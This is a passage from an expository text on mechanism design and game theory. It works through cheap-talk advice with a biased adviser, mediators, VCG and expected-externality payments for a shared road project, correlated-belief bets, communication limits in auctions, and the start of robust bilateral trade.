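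Suppose *b* is 0.05 and the number is 0.40, so the listener wants 0.40 and the adviser wants 0.45. Any action between the two is ex post efficient, because moving it within that range helps one of them and hurts the other. An action outside the range is inefficient, because both would prefer to move it in the same direction.

If the listener believed every report, an adviser who knew 0.40 would say 0.45. If the listener then subtracted 0.05 from every report, the adviser would say 0.50. Any code that let the listener work out the exact number would fail in the same way, because the adviser would always use the code for a slightly higher one.

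### Messages that have to be vague

Take any two actions *a* < *a*′ that the listener chooses in some equilibrium. The adviser is indifferent between them when *θ* + *b* lies halfway between them, so when the number is *θ*\* = (*a* + *a*′)/2 − *b*. An adviser with a lower number prefers *a*. The listener therefore learns from the message that leads to *a* that the number is at most *θ*\*, and never responds with an action above *θ*\*. So *a* ≤ *θ*\*, and substituting the formula for *θ*\* gives *a*′ − *a* ≥ 2*b*. With a bias of 0.05, the actions are at least 0.1 apart, so there are only a few of them, and each message reveals only an interval that contains the number. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct one.

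A listener who knows only the interval chooses its midpoint. Let *x*, *y* and *z* be neighbouring cut-offs. The adviser whose number is *y* must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side, so *y* + *b* is halfway between (*x* + *y*)/2 and (*y* + *z*)/2. This simplifies to

*z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length *ℓ* and there are *N* of them, they fill the range from 0 to 1 when

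*Nℓ* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1.

With *b* = 0.05, the second term is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so at most three messages can carry meaning. The cut-offs are 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133 and 0.467, and the listener's actions are 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. The adviser can in effect say only "low", "medium" or "high", and "high" covers more than half the range.

An interval of length *ℓ* adds *ℓ*³/12 to the listener's expected loss. The total is 0.0159, compared with 1/12, or 0.0833, without advice. The adviser's expected loss is higher by *b*², at 0.0184. The action lies between *θ* and *θ* + 0.05 for only 15% of possible values of *θ*. For the other 85%, a different action would be better for both the adviser and the listener.

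Less informative equilibria exist. With a single cut-off at 0.4, the listener's loss is 0.0233. Cheap talk also always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message and the adviser has no reason to choose them carefully. So talk alone cannot guarantee a good outcome. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, credits Chen, Kartik and Sobel with one argument for expecting the best equilibrium, which is that an adviser whose number is 0 should not wish they could prove it. This adviser wants an action of 0.05. The action is 0.5 under babbling and 0.2 with two messages, so in both cases the adviser would rather prove the number and get 0. With three messages the action is 0.067, which the adviser prefers to 0.

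The vagueness depends on the possible numbers being closely spaced. Suppose the number can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Overstating it by one step would replace an action 0.05 below the adviser's ideal with one 0.2 above it, so honesty is an equilibrium. The outcome is efficient, much as a fixed price was efficient in the sale when values were widely spaced.

### Letting the adviser decide

If the listener hands over the decision, the adviser chooses *θ* + 0.05. The adviser loses nothing, and the listener loses 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss under the best single message. The outcome is ex post efficient because any other action would be worse for the adviser. Handing over the decision is better for the listener than a single message whenever the bias is small enough for a message to carry information. With *N* intervals, the listener's loss from a message is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*²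 − 1)/3, which exceeds *b*² whenever *N* is at least 2.

Handing the decision to the adviser also needs no prior, because the adviser makes the same choice whatever anybody believed beforehand, and the listener loses 0.0025 whatever the number is. By contrast, the cut-offs at 0.133 and 0.467 are right only if all numbers are equally likely. The listener does still need to know that the bias is small compared with their own uncertainty.

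Talk cannot reproduce this arrangement because the listener cannot commit to following the advice. A listener who promises to follow it and then hears 0.45 can work out that the true number is 0.40, and then prefers to break the promise. The adviser foresees this and starts exaggerating again. The waste in this example therefore comes from the listener's freedom to reconsider, whereas the sale failed even with every promise enforced.

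Even an enforceable rule can lead to inefficient outcomes. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) found the enforceable rule that is best for the listener, even when rules can use lotteries. For biases up to 1/2, it lets the adviser choose any action up to a ceiling of 1 − *b*. When *b* = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.95 and the listener loses 0.0023, but whenever the number is above 0.95, the action is too low for both of them. With a ceiling of 1, the listener loses slightly more, 0.0024, but there is never another action that both would prefer.

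Without payments, every ex post efficient rule has this form, with a ceiling of at least 1. At a ceiling of 1, the listener's loss is *b*² − 2*b*³/3, which exceeds 1/12, the loss from deciding alone, when *b* is above about 0.33. Above that bias, a listener who may refuse would reject every efficient rule.

### What a longer conversation adds

Krishna and Morgan found in 2004 that a second round of talk can help even when only the adviser has private information. In their construction for a bias of 0.05, the adviser first says whether the number is above or below 0.4. If it is below, the adviser also says whether it is above or below 0.1. If it is above 0.4, the conversation continues with probability 3/8, and the adviser says whether the number is above or below 0.6; otherwise the conversation ends and the listener chooses 0.7.

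An adviser whose number is exactly 0.4 wants 0.45. Saying "below" leads to 0.25, a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" leads to 0.5 with probability 3/8 and to 0.7 with probability 5/8, an average loss that is also 0.04. If the talk always continued, saying "above" would always lead to 0.5, and advisers with somewhat lower numbers would say it too. They truthfully say "below" because "above" might lead to 0.7.

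The players have to run this lottery jointly because neither can be trusted to run it alone. The listener, for example, would always want the talk to continue. Both name a whole number from 0 to 7 at the same moment, add the two, subtract 8 if the sum is above 7, and continue if the result is 0, 1 or 2. As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot change the odds.

The listener's loss falls from 0.01593 to 0.01583, or less than 1%. Longer conversations can matter much more in other games. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) describes every equilibrium payoff that conversation can produce in two-person games where one side is better informed, with no limit on the number of rounds. According to Wolitzky, the paper shows that alternating messages from the informed player with jointly run lotteries is enough to produce these payoffs, though its description is hard to apply outside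 simple examples.

### The most that any conversation can do

To show that no conversation does better than 0.01583, we can add a neutral mediator who hears the adviser in private and can recommend an action but not impose it. As in the revelation principle, the mediator can copy any conversation, and the adviser has no reason to lie. The listener must also be willing to obey. This holds because the recommended action was best after every conversation that could have led to it. So every equilibrium of any form of unverified talk corresponds to an equilibrium with a mediator, an honest adviser and an obedient listener. In *The art of brevity*, Alonso and Rantakari (2022) credit this version of the principle to Forges (1986) and Myerson (1986).

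Goltsman and colleagues used it to find the limit. Let *L* be the listener's average loss, *A*(*θ*) the adviser's expected loss when the number is *θ*, and *y*(*θ*) the average action at that number. Comparing neighbouring lies, as in the proof for the sale, shows that *A*(*θ*) changes at the rate 2(*θ* + *b* − *y*(*θ*)). Averaging over all numbers gives

average of *A* = *A*(0) + 2 × average of (1 − *θ*)(*θ* + *b* − *y*(*θ*)).

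Obedience means that each recommended action equals the average number given that recommendation. It follows that the average action is 1/2, that the average of *θy*(*θ*) is 1/3 − *L*, and that the average of *A* is *L* + *b*². Substituting these gives

*L* = (*b*(1 − *b*) + *A*(0))/3.

Since *A*(0) cannot be negative, *L* is at least *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is 0.01583 for a bias of 0.05. The two-round conversation reaches this limit because an adviser whose number is 0 gets exactly the action 0.05.

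At larger biases, noise that only the mediator sees helps. With a bias of 0.3, a single message sent without a mediator conveys nothing. If the adviser could say "below 0.133", the listener would choose 0.067, far less than any such adviser wants, so nobody would say it. A mediator can instead recommend 0.3 after "below 0.133" and 0.567 after "above", but recommend 0.3 anyway in 13.5% of the "above" cases. A listener who hears 0.3 cannot tell whether the number is low or the mediator has ignored the report. The average number given that recommendation is 0.3, so the listener follows it. Low reports now lead to an action the adviser accepts, which makes them credible. Blume, Board and Kawamura proposed this scheme as a channel that sometimes loses messages, and Goltsman and colleagues proved that no mediator can improve on it.

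The table gives the listener's expected loss under each arrangement. Only the arrangement with a ceiling of 1 is ex post efficient. If the listener decides alone, the expected loss is 0.0833.

| Bias | Best single message | Best mediator | Adviser decides, ceiling of 1 | Adviser decides, ceiling best for the listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0024 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0093 | 0.0087 |
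| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0347 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0720 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.1173 | 0.0747 |

The outcome depends on how the bias varies with the number as well as on its average size. Suppose the adviser wants 1.1 times the number, so that the bias averages 0.05 but is zero when the number is 0. A single message can then have infinitely many meanings, with cut-offs at 0.537, 0.288, 0.155 and so on towards 0. The listener's loss is 0.0098, compared with 0.0159 when the bias is always 0.05. Alonso and Rantakari proved that in games like this one, where interests coincide at some point, no mediator can do better than a single direct message.

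### Replacing the mediator

Goltsman and colleagues showed that a conversation of limited length matches the best mediator in their model only if the bias *b* is at most 1/8. To match the mediator, an adviser whose number is 0 must get the action *b*. Because the listener chooses the average of the possible numbers, every number from 0 to 2*b* must then lead to *b*. An adviser whose number is just below 2*b* wants an action of almost 3*b*, so *b* is about 2*b* too low. Claiming a higher number leads to an action no higher than the midpoint of the remaining numbers, 1/2 + *b*, which is about 1/2 − 2*b* from what the adviser wants. If *b* exceeds 1/8, that distance is smaller than 2*b*, so the adviser lies. Longer conversations still beat a single message up to a bias of about 0.354. Wolitzky knew of no informative conversation above that, although a mediator helps up to 0.5.

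The trouble with two people is that the listener hears everything the adviser says, so nothing can hide whether a report got lost. Larger groups can hide things by splitting a secret into parts that mean nothing separately. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, worked out how many players this takes when each acts alone for their own gain:

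- Four or more players can always replace a mediator by talking among themselves, in a limited number of rounds and without knowing each other's payoffs.
- Three players can do so if they know the payoffs and have a punishment, meaning a way to play that leaves a lone cheat worse off than the equilibrium would. In general no fixed number of rounds is enough, because the threat of punishment eventually loses its force.
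- Two players cannot do so in general, even approximately. With cryptography, which rests on problems too hard for the players to compute, they can come as close as they like.

These limits apply to some games but not all, which is why an adviser with a small bias can manage without a mediator. Abraham and colleagues also showed that earlier protocols for two and three players, which were claimed to finish in a bounded number of rounds, could not be right in general. Heller, Solan and Tomala found in *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information* that when all players always have the same information, three players are enough to obtain every payoff a mediator could offer.

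*Bayesian Conversations* (Paes Leme, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) studies two people who both hold private information and commit in advance to a whole conversation, after which one of them acts. The paper gives an example in which, even with this commitment, no conversation achieves as much total welfare as a mediator. If each person has two types and the one who acts has two options, either six messages are enough for the best conversation or adding messages keeps improving the outcome indefinitely.

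### Why lotteries and efficiency rarely mix

Lotteries make advice more informative, but they have a cost of their own. In the model with squared losses, the adviser and the listener would both prefer the average action for certain to any gamble around it. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Communication Lead to Efficiency?*, proved a far more general result for games with finitely many states of the world and finitely many actions. Count the actions that an outcome uses with positive probability in each state, and add up the counts. With *k* players and *m* states, the outcome can be efficient only if

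total number of actions used < *k* + *m*.

The result holds generically, meaning for all payoffs except a negligible set that requires exact coincidences. With two players, an efficient outcome can therefore use a lottery between two actions in at most one state. Efficiency here is ex ante and relative to every feasible outcome, whether or not it is incentive compatible.

An efficient outcome must maximise the same weighted sum of payoffs in every state. With two players, if the outcome mixes two actions in some state, both must give the same sum, which fixes the ratio between the players' weights. A second lottery in another state would also fix the ratio, and the two ratios would match only by coincidence. Each further player adds one more ratio and so allows one more action in the lotteries. As long as every state has positive probability, the condition on the weighted sum does not involve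 the prior, so uncertainty about the prior cannot make an outcome that fails it efficient. In the revised version, *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2026), Arieli and colleagues showed that when no single state has positive probability, efficient outcomes generically involve no lotteries, except in a set of states with probability zero.

Ex post efficiency is less strict because it judges each state separately. Two players can mix two actions in every state and the outcome can still be efficient, because the weights may differ from state to state. The theorem therefore rules out more when players judge an outcome before the state is known.

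The result is stronger for cheap talk, where a lottery over actions in even one state generically makes the outcome inefficient. If the adviser sometimes sends one message and sometimes another in the same state, the adviser must be indifferent between the resulting actions. The listener almost never is, so always taking the action the listener prefers would make the listener better off and the adviser no worse off.

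An example from Arieli and colleagues has two equally likely states. The adviser earns 10 from action A, 0 from B and 3 from C in either state. The listener gets 8, 6.4 and 4 from the same actions in state 1, and 4, 6.4 and 8 in state 2. The example has two other actions, which play no part here. In an informative equilibrium, one message leaves the listener 60% sure of state 1 and the other leaves them 60% sure of state 2. After the message that favors state 2, the listener picks C. After the message that favors state 1, the listener is indifferent between A and B and picks A with probability 0.3, so the adviser expects 3 from either message. But whenever the listener picks B in state 1, both would have been better off with A.

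Arieli and colleagues proved that cheap talk is efficient only when the listener is certain to take the adviser's favourite action, provided that the adviser's payoff never depends on the state, no two actions give the adviser the same payoff, and each action is the listener's best choice under some belief. Under these conditions, any talk that changes the listener's decision is inefficient. Avoiding lotteries does not guarantee efficiency, since the three-message equilibrium uses none and still leads to some waste 85% of the time.

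### Several advisers

Now suppose that two advisers both know the number, both have a bias of 0.05, and report at the same time. If the reports agree, the listener acts on them. If they disagree, the listener believes the number is 0 and chooses 0. When only one adviser lies, the listener therefore chooses 0, which is never closer to what that adviser wants than the true number. Honesty is thus an equilibrium in which the listener learns the exact number, and plain talk is fully efficient.

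But the advisers can agree beforehand to add 0.05 to the number. Their reports then match, both get their ideal action, and neither wants to break the agreement, because a mismatch would trigger the 0. A listener who expects this is in effect facing one adviser, and gets only the three vague messages again. Also, if each adviser occasionally misperceives the number, a disagreement no longer shows that the number is 0. Wolitzky reports Battaglini's finding that, with sufficiently large biases, full revelation in one dimension fails if there is even a tiny chance of such errors.

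Honest advice can be easier to get when a decision has two dimensions. Suppose a firm must set budgets for hiring and for equipment, one adviser wants too much hiring, and the other wants too much equipment. If each reports only on the item they have no stake in, neither gains by lying. They could still collude by inflating each other's favourite item, but the agreement would not hold because each would prefer to report honestly while the other kept inflating. Battaglini proved that full revelation of this kind is possible for almost any pair of biases and survives small errors. Ambrus and Takahashi found that it can fail when the possible needs are limited. For example, if the two needs together cannot exceed some total, understating one makes room for a higher value of the other.

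Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, studied advisers who can lie but bear a higher cost for bigger lies, a case between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. The listener chooses between two actions, and an outcome is efficient if the choice is right and nobody spends anything on lying. A single adviser always wastes something on persuasion. Consulting two advisers privately can be efficient, since one of them cannot sway the listener alone, but it fails if they collude. Among simple protocols, which differ only in whether the advisers share a bias and whether their reports are public, only one is both efficient and safe against collusion. In that protocol, two advisers with opposed interests report publicly, one after the other. The first report sets a burden of proof for the second, which leads both advisers to report truthfully.

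Vaccari adds that no protocol would be efficient in this setting if lies were free. This is right for opposed advisers, because when they contradict each other the listener cannot tell who is lying, and either action would favour an adviser who may be. The claim seems too strong for two advisers who share a bias and cannot collude. The listener can adopt the rule of taking the action they favour only if both recommend it, so neither adviser can change the outcome by lying when the other tells the truth.

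## A shared project paid for by its users

Unlike the adviser and the listener, who could not pay each other, neighbours who want their road resurfaced have to cover the cost. Suppose the work costs 100, resident A values it at 60 and resident B at 70, and each knows only their own value. Together they value the work at 30 more than it costs, so it should go ahead. But if they share the cost in proportion to the values they report, each can lower their own share by reporting less, and if both understate too much, the road won't be resurfaced.

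### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

The payments that made honest reporting safe in the sale also make it safe here. The project goes ahead if the two reports total more than 100, and each resident pays the part of the cost that the other's report doesn't cover. A reported 60 and B reported 70, so A pays 100 − 70 = 30 and B pays 100 − 60 = 40.

As in the sale, a player's report does not affect that player's own price. It only affects whether the project goes ahead at that price, so A does best to report 60 whether or not B is honest. A doesn't have to form beliefs about B, and the rules can be set without a prior.

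The payments total 70, which is 30 short of the cost. With two residents, the shortfall always equals the surplus, here 60 + 70 − 100 = 30. A and B each gain the whole surplus, so together they gain 60, and an outsider has to supply the extra 30. With ten residents, the outsider would have to supply nine times the surplus.

As in the sale, an extra charge that depends only on the other's report can reduce the bill without giving anyone a reason to lie. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) analyses a popular version, which adds the amount by which the other's report exceeds an equal share of the cost. This version never runs a deficit. When A's value is 60 and B's is 70, each pays 50 and the budget balances. But when B's value is only 45, A pays 55 and B pays 50, so 5 is left over. Returning it to the residents would give them a reason to lie, so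 it has to go to someone else, and the outcome is not ex post efficient. B also pays 50 for something worth 45.

No choice of extra charges balances the budget every time. Balance would require the two charges to add up to the surplus for every pair of reports. Suppose each resident reports either 40 or 70. The surplus is 0 if both report 40, 40 if both report 70, and 10 if they report one of each. The two matching pairs involve the same four charges as the two mixed pairs, so the charges must have the same total in both cases. But the surpluses add up to 40 for the matching pairs and 20 for the mixed pairs. When values can lie anywhere in a range, mechanisms of this kind are the only efficient ones in which honesty is always best, so the conflict does not come from a poor choice of payments.

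A resident pays more than an equal share only if their report changes the decision, and Hellwig proved that when everyone must take part, the total money left over tends to zero as the group grows. But according to Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, Mailath and Postlewaite showed that if people may refuse and their values are independent, the probability of providing the good falls to zero as the group grows. Each person has almost no influence on the decision, so each has an incentive to claim a low value.

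### Paying for the expected effect on others

As in the sale, the budget can balance if honesty only has to be best on average. d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979), in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, replaced the other people's actual gains with their expected gains, so the mechanism is often called the expected-externality mechanism. Let *g<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>*) be the total payoff that everyone except person *i* can expect from the decision if *i* reports *a<sub>i</sub>* and the others are honest. With *n* people, person *i* receives

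*g<sub>i</sub>*(*a<sub>i</sub>*) − (1/(*n* − 1)) × (sum of *g<sub>j</sub>*(*a<sub>j</sub>*) over everyone else).

Each player's *g* is added once, in that player's own payment, and subtracted with a weight of 1/(*n* − 1) in each of the other *n* − 1 players' payments. The payments therefore sum to zero for every set of reports.

Honesty is an equilibrium because the second term does not depend on *i*'s report. The remaining terms are *i*'s own payoff and the others' expected payoff, which add up to the group's expected total. The decision rule maximises that total when it has the right information, so *i* wants to report honestly.

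To apply this to the road, let each resident pay 50 if the work goes ahead, and suppose that each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If A reports *a*, the work goes ahead when B's value is above 100 − *a*. B's expected gain, after paying 50, is then

*g*(*a*) = *a*(100 − *a*)/200.

A earns 12 by reporting 60 and B earns 10.50 by reporting 70, so B in effect pays A 1.50. In total, A pays 48.50 and B pays 51.50.

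| Values of A and B | Does the work go ahead? | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, with an outside subsidy | Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, never in deficit | Expected externality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 70 | Yes | A pays 30, B pays 40; outsider adds 30 | A pays 50, B pays 50 | A pays 48.50, B pays 51.50 |
| 60 and 45 | Yes | A pays 55, B pays 40; outsider adds 5 | A pays 55, B pays 50; 5 is left over | A pays 50.38, B pays 49.62 |
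| 60 and 30 | No | Nobody pays | B pays 10; 10 is left over | B pays A 1.50 |

An honest resident with value *θ* expects *θ*²/200 − 8.33 from this mechanism, just as a buyer in the uniform sale expected *v*²/2 less an entry fee of 1/12. As in that sale, both would sign up before learning their values, but a resident who knows theirs is below about 41 would refuse. No other balanced payment rule could remove the problem, because 100 − B's value corresponds to the seller's cost.

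The function *g* also depends on the prior. Suppose that values are spread evenly between 25 and 75, and the residents know this, but the rules still use the old formula. Suppose also that A's value is 60 and B is honest. If A reports 60, A expects 7 from the road and 12 from *g*, a total of 19. If A reports 70, A expects 9 and 10.50, a total of 19.50. If B's value is 35, A's exaggeration gets the road built although it is worth only 95, less than it costs. This example is symmetric enough to still have an efficient equilibrium, in which both residents overstate their distance from 50 by the same factor and the errors cancel out, but the rules don't ensure this in general.

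d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's main formula assumes that a person's beliefs about the others are common knowledge and do not depend on that person's own type. They called this assumption very restrictive and showed that, with finitely many types, a weaker condition on beliefs is enough. Hellwig extended the mechanism to people whose values all depend on a shared, unobserved shock, such as the state of the economy. He also showed that, with more than two participants, no efficient, balanced mechanism that treats everyone alike makes honesty an equilibrium for every prior of this kind, so the reliance on a prior is unavoidable.

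### Bets on a neighbour's report

If both values depend on how much traffic the road carries, they are correlated, and a mechanism can make the residents bet on each other's reports, as it could with the traders. Cremer and McLean showed in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985) and *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) how a seller can use such bets to earn as much from an auction as if the bidders had no private information. The same method works for a shared project.

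Suppose each of the two residents is equally likely to value the road at 20 or 90, so the work is worthwhile unless both values are 20. If the values were independent, a resident with value 90 who claimed 20 would still get the road half the time and would save up to 70 each time. Honesty would therefore have to give that resident an expected gain of at least 35. The two residents' expected gains would total at least 35, but the road creates an average surplus of only 25, so efficiency would be impossible without a subsidy.

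Now suppose the two values match with probability 0.8. A coordinator charges each resident their reported value if the work goes ahead, and also makes each take a bet, winning 20 if the two reports match and losing 80 if they differ. The bet is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0 to an honest resident. A liar's report matches the neighbour's only 20% of the time, so the bet is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 80 = −60. A resident with value 90 who claims 20 gains 0.8 × 70 = 56 on the road but loses 60 on the bet, so honesty is an equilibrium and the decision is always right.

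The coordinator collects an average surplus of 34 and can promise in advance to return 17 to each resident. Every type then expects to gain 17, so participation is voluntary. The budget balances on average but can be far out of balance in a particular case. The coordinator pays out 74 if both values are 20 and takes in 136 if the values differ.

In general, such bets exist if no type's beliefs about the other players are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. Two types with the same beliefs would value every bet equally, so no bet could separate them. According to *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (2003), Robert showed that the method also fails if players dislike risk or cannot be made to pay large losses.

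Even in this example, honesty is only one of the equilibria. If both residents always claim 20, their reports always match, and each collects 20 from the bet and 17 from the rebate while the road goes unrepaired. Neither gains by changing their report alone. Both prefer this outcome to honesty, and the coordinator bears the expense.

### Who takes the other side of the bet

Without a coordinator, the residents would have to pay each other's winnings, so a resident who collects when the neighbour's report looks false has a reason to make it look false. With two residents, this problem has no solution here. If one resident lies, the reports differ 80% of the time instead of 20%, whichever one it is, so no rule can single out the liar for a fine.

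A third resident can break the tie. Suppose three neighbours all have the same value with probability 70%, and otherwise each is equally likely to be the odd one out. Whoever reports a different value from the other two pays 200, which those two share. An honest resident loses 200 with probability 10% and gains 100 with probability 20%, and so breaks even on average. A liar loses 200 with probability 70% and gains 100 with probability 20%, for an average loss of 120.

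If the work costs 150, it is worthwhile when at least two of the three neighbours value it at 90. They can split the cost in proportion to their reported values, so nobody pays more than the road is worth to them. A neighbour who understates their value saves at most 35 on the cost but loses 120 on the bet. This mechanism is efficient, voluntary and incentive compatible, and its payments always cover the cost exactly.

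Kosenok and Severinov found the general condition for such schemes, which they call identifiability. It requires that whenever the reports follow a pattern other than the one the prior predicts, there is some player and some report for which that player lying alone could not have produced the pattern. The mechanism can then reward that player with the fines it collects from the possible liars. Together with Cremer and McLean's condition, identifiability is enough to implement every efficient decision rule with voluntary participation and a balanced budget, and to divide the surplus among the types in any way. If either condition fails, efficiency is impossible for some payoffs. Both conditions hold for almost all priors when there are at least three players and none has too many types compared with the others. Identifiability fails when there are two players with the same number of types.

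### When the assumed odds are slightly wrong

In the two-resident example, suppose the values match with probability 0.75, not 0.8. The bet now costs an honest resident 5 on average. A resident with value 90 who claims 20 loses 55 on the bet but gains 52.50 on the road. The net loss is 2.50, which is less than 5, so lying is better.

Larger bets would restore honesty, but they also increase the loss from the error in the prior. If the stakes are five times as large, an honest resident expects to lose 25, more than the rebate of 17, and stays out. Doubling the stakes would happen to work despite this error, but choosing the right size requires some idea of how wrong the prior is.

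The problem is worse when the correlation is weak, because honest and dishonest residents then have nearly the same odds of winning the bet. If the values match with probability 0.51, deterring lies about a road that costs 100 takes a bet in which an honest resident wins about 875 or loses about 911. If the true probability is 0.50, that resident loses about 18 on average and gets a rebate of less than 13, so an error of one percentage point is enough to make residents stay out.

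Kosenok and Severinov give an example with four households in which efficient provision is impossible if values are independent, but becomes possible after an arbitrarily small shift in probability towards the cases where all four agree. This jump reflects more about the unlimited stakes and exact odds that the model allows than about what four households could achieve. Hellwig calls mechanisms of this kind "highly nonrobust".

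Economists disagree about which assumption is most to blame. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that a seller who does not know the prior can instead use a fairly small number of samples from the true distribution. On this view, the weak point is the assumption that bidders know the exact odds and accept any bet that is fair on average. *Auction Design with Data-Driven Misspecifications* (2021) points out that if some bidders have mistaken beliefs, the designer must also know exactly how those bidders formed them.

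Researchers also disagree about how common the required priors are. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, showed that the claim that almost all priors allow full extraction depends on comparing only priors with the same finite number of types. Suppose the family of possible priors instead includes every mixture of its members. If a player's beliefs do not reveal their value in even one member, then in almost all members the seller cannot extract everything, because mixing that one prior into any other creates types who hold the same beliefs but have different values. This family seems more natural for a designer who is unsure which prior is correct.

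### Knowing something about somebody else's value

So far each resident's value has depended only on what that resident knows. Now suppose A has read the engineer's report and knows both the road's value to A, *x*, and its value to B, *y*. B has not read the report. The work should go ahead if *x* + *y* is more than 100. If *x* is 60, it should go ahead when *y* is 50 but not when it is 30.

Any mechanism offers A a menu of decisions and payments. A's payoff depends on *x*, the decision and the payment, but not on *y*. Two versions of A with *x* = 60 therefore rank the menu the same way, whatever they know about B. If the road costs A exactly 60, both are indifferent and could choose what is best for B. But an A with *x* = 61 faces the same menu and strictly prefers the road at 60, even when *y* is 30. So except at isolated values of *x*, the decision cannot depend on *y*, and it will sometimes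 be wrong.

An unlimited subsidy would not fix this failure, nor would compulsory participation or exact knowledge of the prior. The menu could sometimes lead to the right decision if A's knowledge had only one dimension, so that *x* determined *y*, but with several dimensions it generally cannot. Kosenok and Severinov report that Jehiel and Moldovanu proved in 2001 that, when players' types are independent and have several dimensions, efficient mechanisms exist only in exceptional cases. Correlation could help again by allowing bets on what A knows, but those bets would also require exact odds.

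### A billion numbers

Reporting private information can be a burden even if every player is sincere, as Segal (2006) stresses in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*. The revelation principle lets each player report a complete type, however long the report. In an auction of 30 different items, a bidder may care about combinations, such as two neighbouring plots of land that are worth more together. A full report then gives a value for each of the 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 possible bundles.

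Taking turns can shorten a conversation. In an example from Segal, two bidders each value one object at 0, 1, 2 or 3. Reporting both values in full takes four bits, or four yes-or-no answers. Two bits are always enough to allocate the object efficiently if the first bidder says whether their value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3) and the second then decides who gets it. After "low", the second bidder takes the object unless their own value is 0, and after "high", they take it only if their value is 3.

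Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices*, proved that no such trick works for bundles in general. Suppose there are two bidders, and the first has a list of values *v*. The second can have a mirror-image list that makes every division of the items equally good, because whatever the first bidder gains from a bundle, the second loses by giving it up. Now suppose that a different list *w* and its mirror image would lead to the same conversation. Each bidder sees only their own list, so a bidder with *v* and one with the mirror image of *w* would also have that conversation, as would a bidder with *w* and one with the mirror image of *v*. All four pairs must then end with the same division of the items. For that division to be efficient for both mixed pairs, the first bidder must get a bundle for which *v* exceeds *w* by the most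 and also by the least. The difference is then the same for every bundle, including the empty one, where both values are 0, so the lists are identical, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. The protocol therefore needs a different conversation for every possible list, and the conversation must carry as much information as one bidder's full report.

Accepting less than full efficiency does not help much. A seller can auction all the items as one bundle, which takes one number from each bidder and, with two bidders, always achieves at least half of the largest possible total value. Guaranteeing any higher share can require at least 155 million bits for 30 items. Nisan and Segal showed that even with a known prior, there are cases where beating the single bundle on average takes communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

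Efficient auctions of many items therefore depend on knowing something about the bidders' tastes in advance. If the items are substitutes, so that a higher price for one never reduces demand for another, 30 prices are enough to confirm an efficient division. If the items are identical, two bidders must exchange at least as many numbers as there are items to reach exact efficiency, but they can come within any fixed percentage of it using a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the number of items. If we know only that each extra item adds less value the more a bidder already has, a short conversation again cannot guarantee exact efficiency. Selling the items one at a time to whoever reports the highest added value still achieves at least half of the maximum total value if the bidders report honestly.

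## A sale whose rules cannot use the prior

The organiser of the road project had to know the prior to calculate the expected-externality payments or the bets on a neighbour's report, and a small error in the prior could make lying profitable. Robert Wilson criticised this style of design in a 1987 chapter, now online as *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes* (2013). He argued that game theory is good at analysing trading rules that everyone really does know, but weak where it assumes that everyone also knows everyone else's probability estimates. Economists call this the Wilson doctrine and usually read it as a demand for rules that contain no details of a particular market. The chapter also discusses whether familiar rules, such as sealed-bid and oral double auctions, are incentive efficient in a wide range of markets.

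### Honesty for every belief

Suppose a mediator asks a seller for her cost and a buyer for his value, and must use the same rules whatever the traders believe about each other. The buyer might be certain that the seller's cost is 0.3, so honesty must be his best choice at that cost, and likewise at every other cost. Conversely, if honesty is best at each cost, it is also best on average, whatever the odds. The same argument applies to the seller. So honesty is best under all beliefs exactly when neither trader would regret it after learning the other's cost or value.

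Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, proved a much more general version, in which players may hold any beliefs about each other's values, each other's beliefs, and so on. The equivalence holds if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of values, or if payments are unrestricted. It can fail if several outcomes are acceptable and payments must balance, although Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, note that it still holds with two players. In a sale, where each trader's payoff depends only on their own value, the condition makes honesty a *dominant strategy*, meaning it is best whatever the other trader reports.

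### Why only posted prices are left

Suppose a mechanism has dominant strategies, voluntary participation and no lotteries, and the seller receives everything the buyer pays. If it sells at a price of 40 when the seller reports 30 and the buyer reports 70, it must also sell at 40 when the buyer reports 80. If the price were higher, a buyer with value 80 would claim 70, and if it were lower, a buyer with value 70 would claim 80. For the same reason, the price stays at 40 if the seller reports 20.

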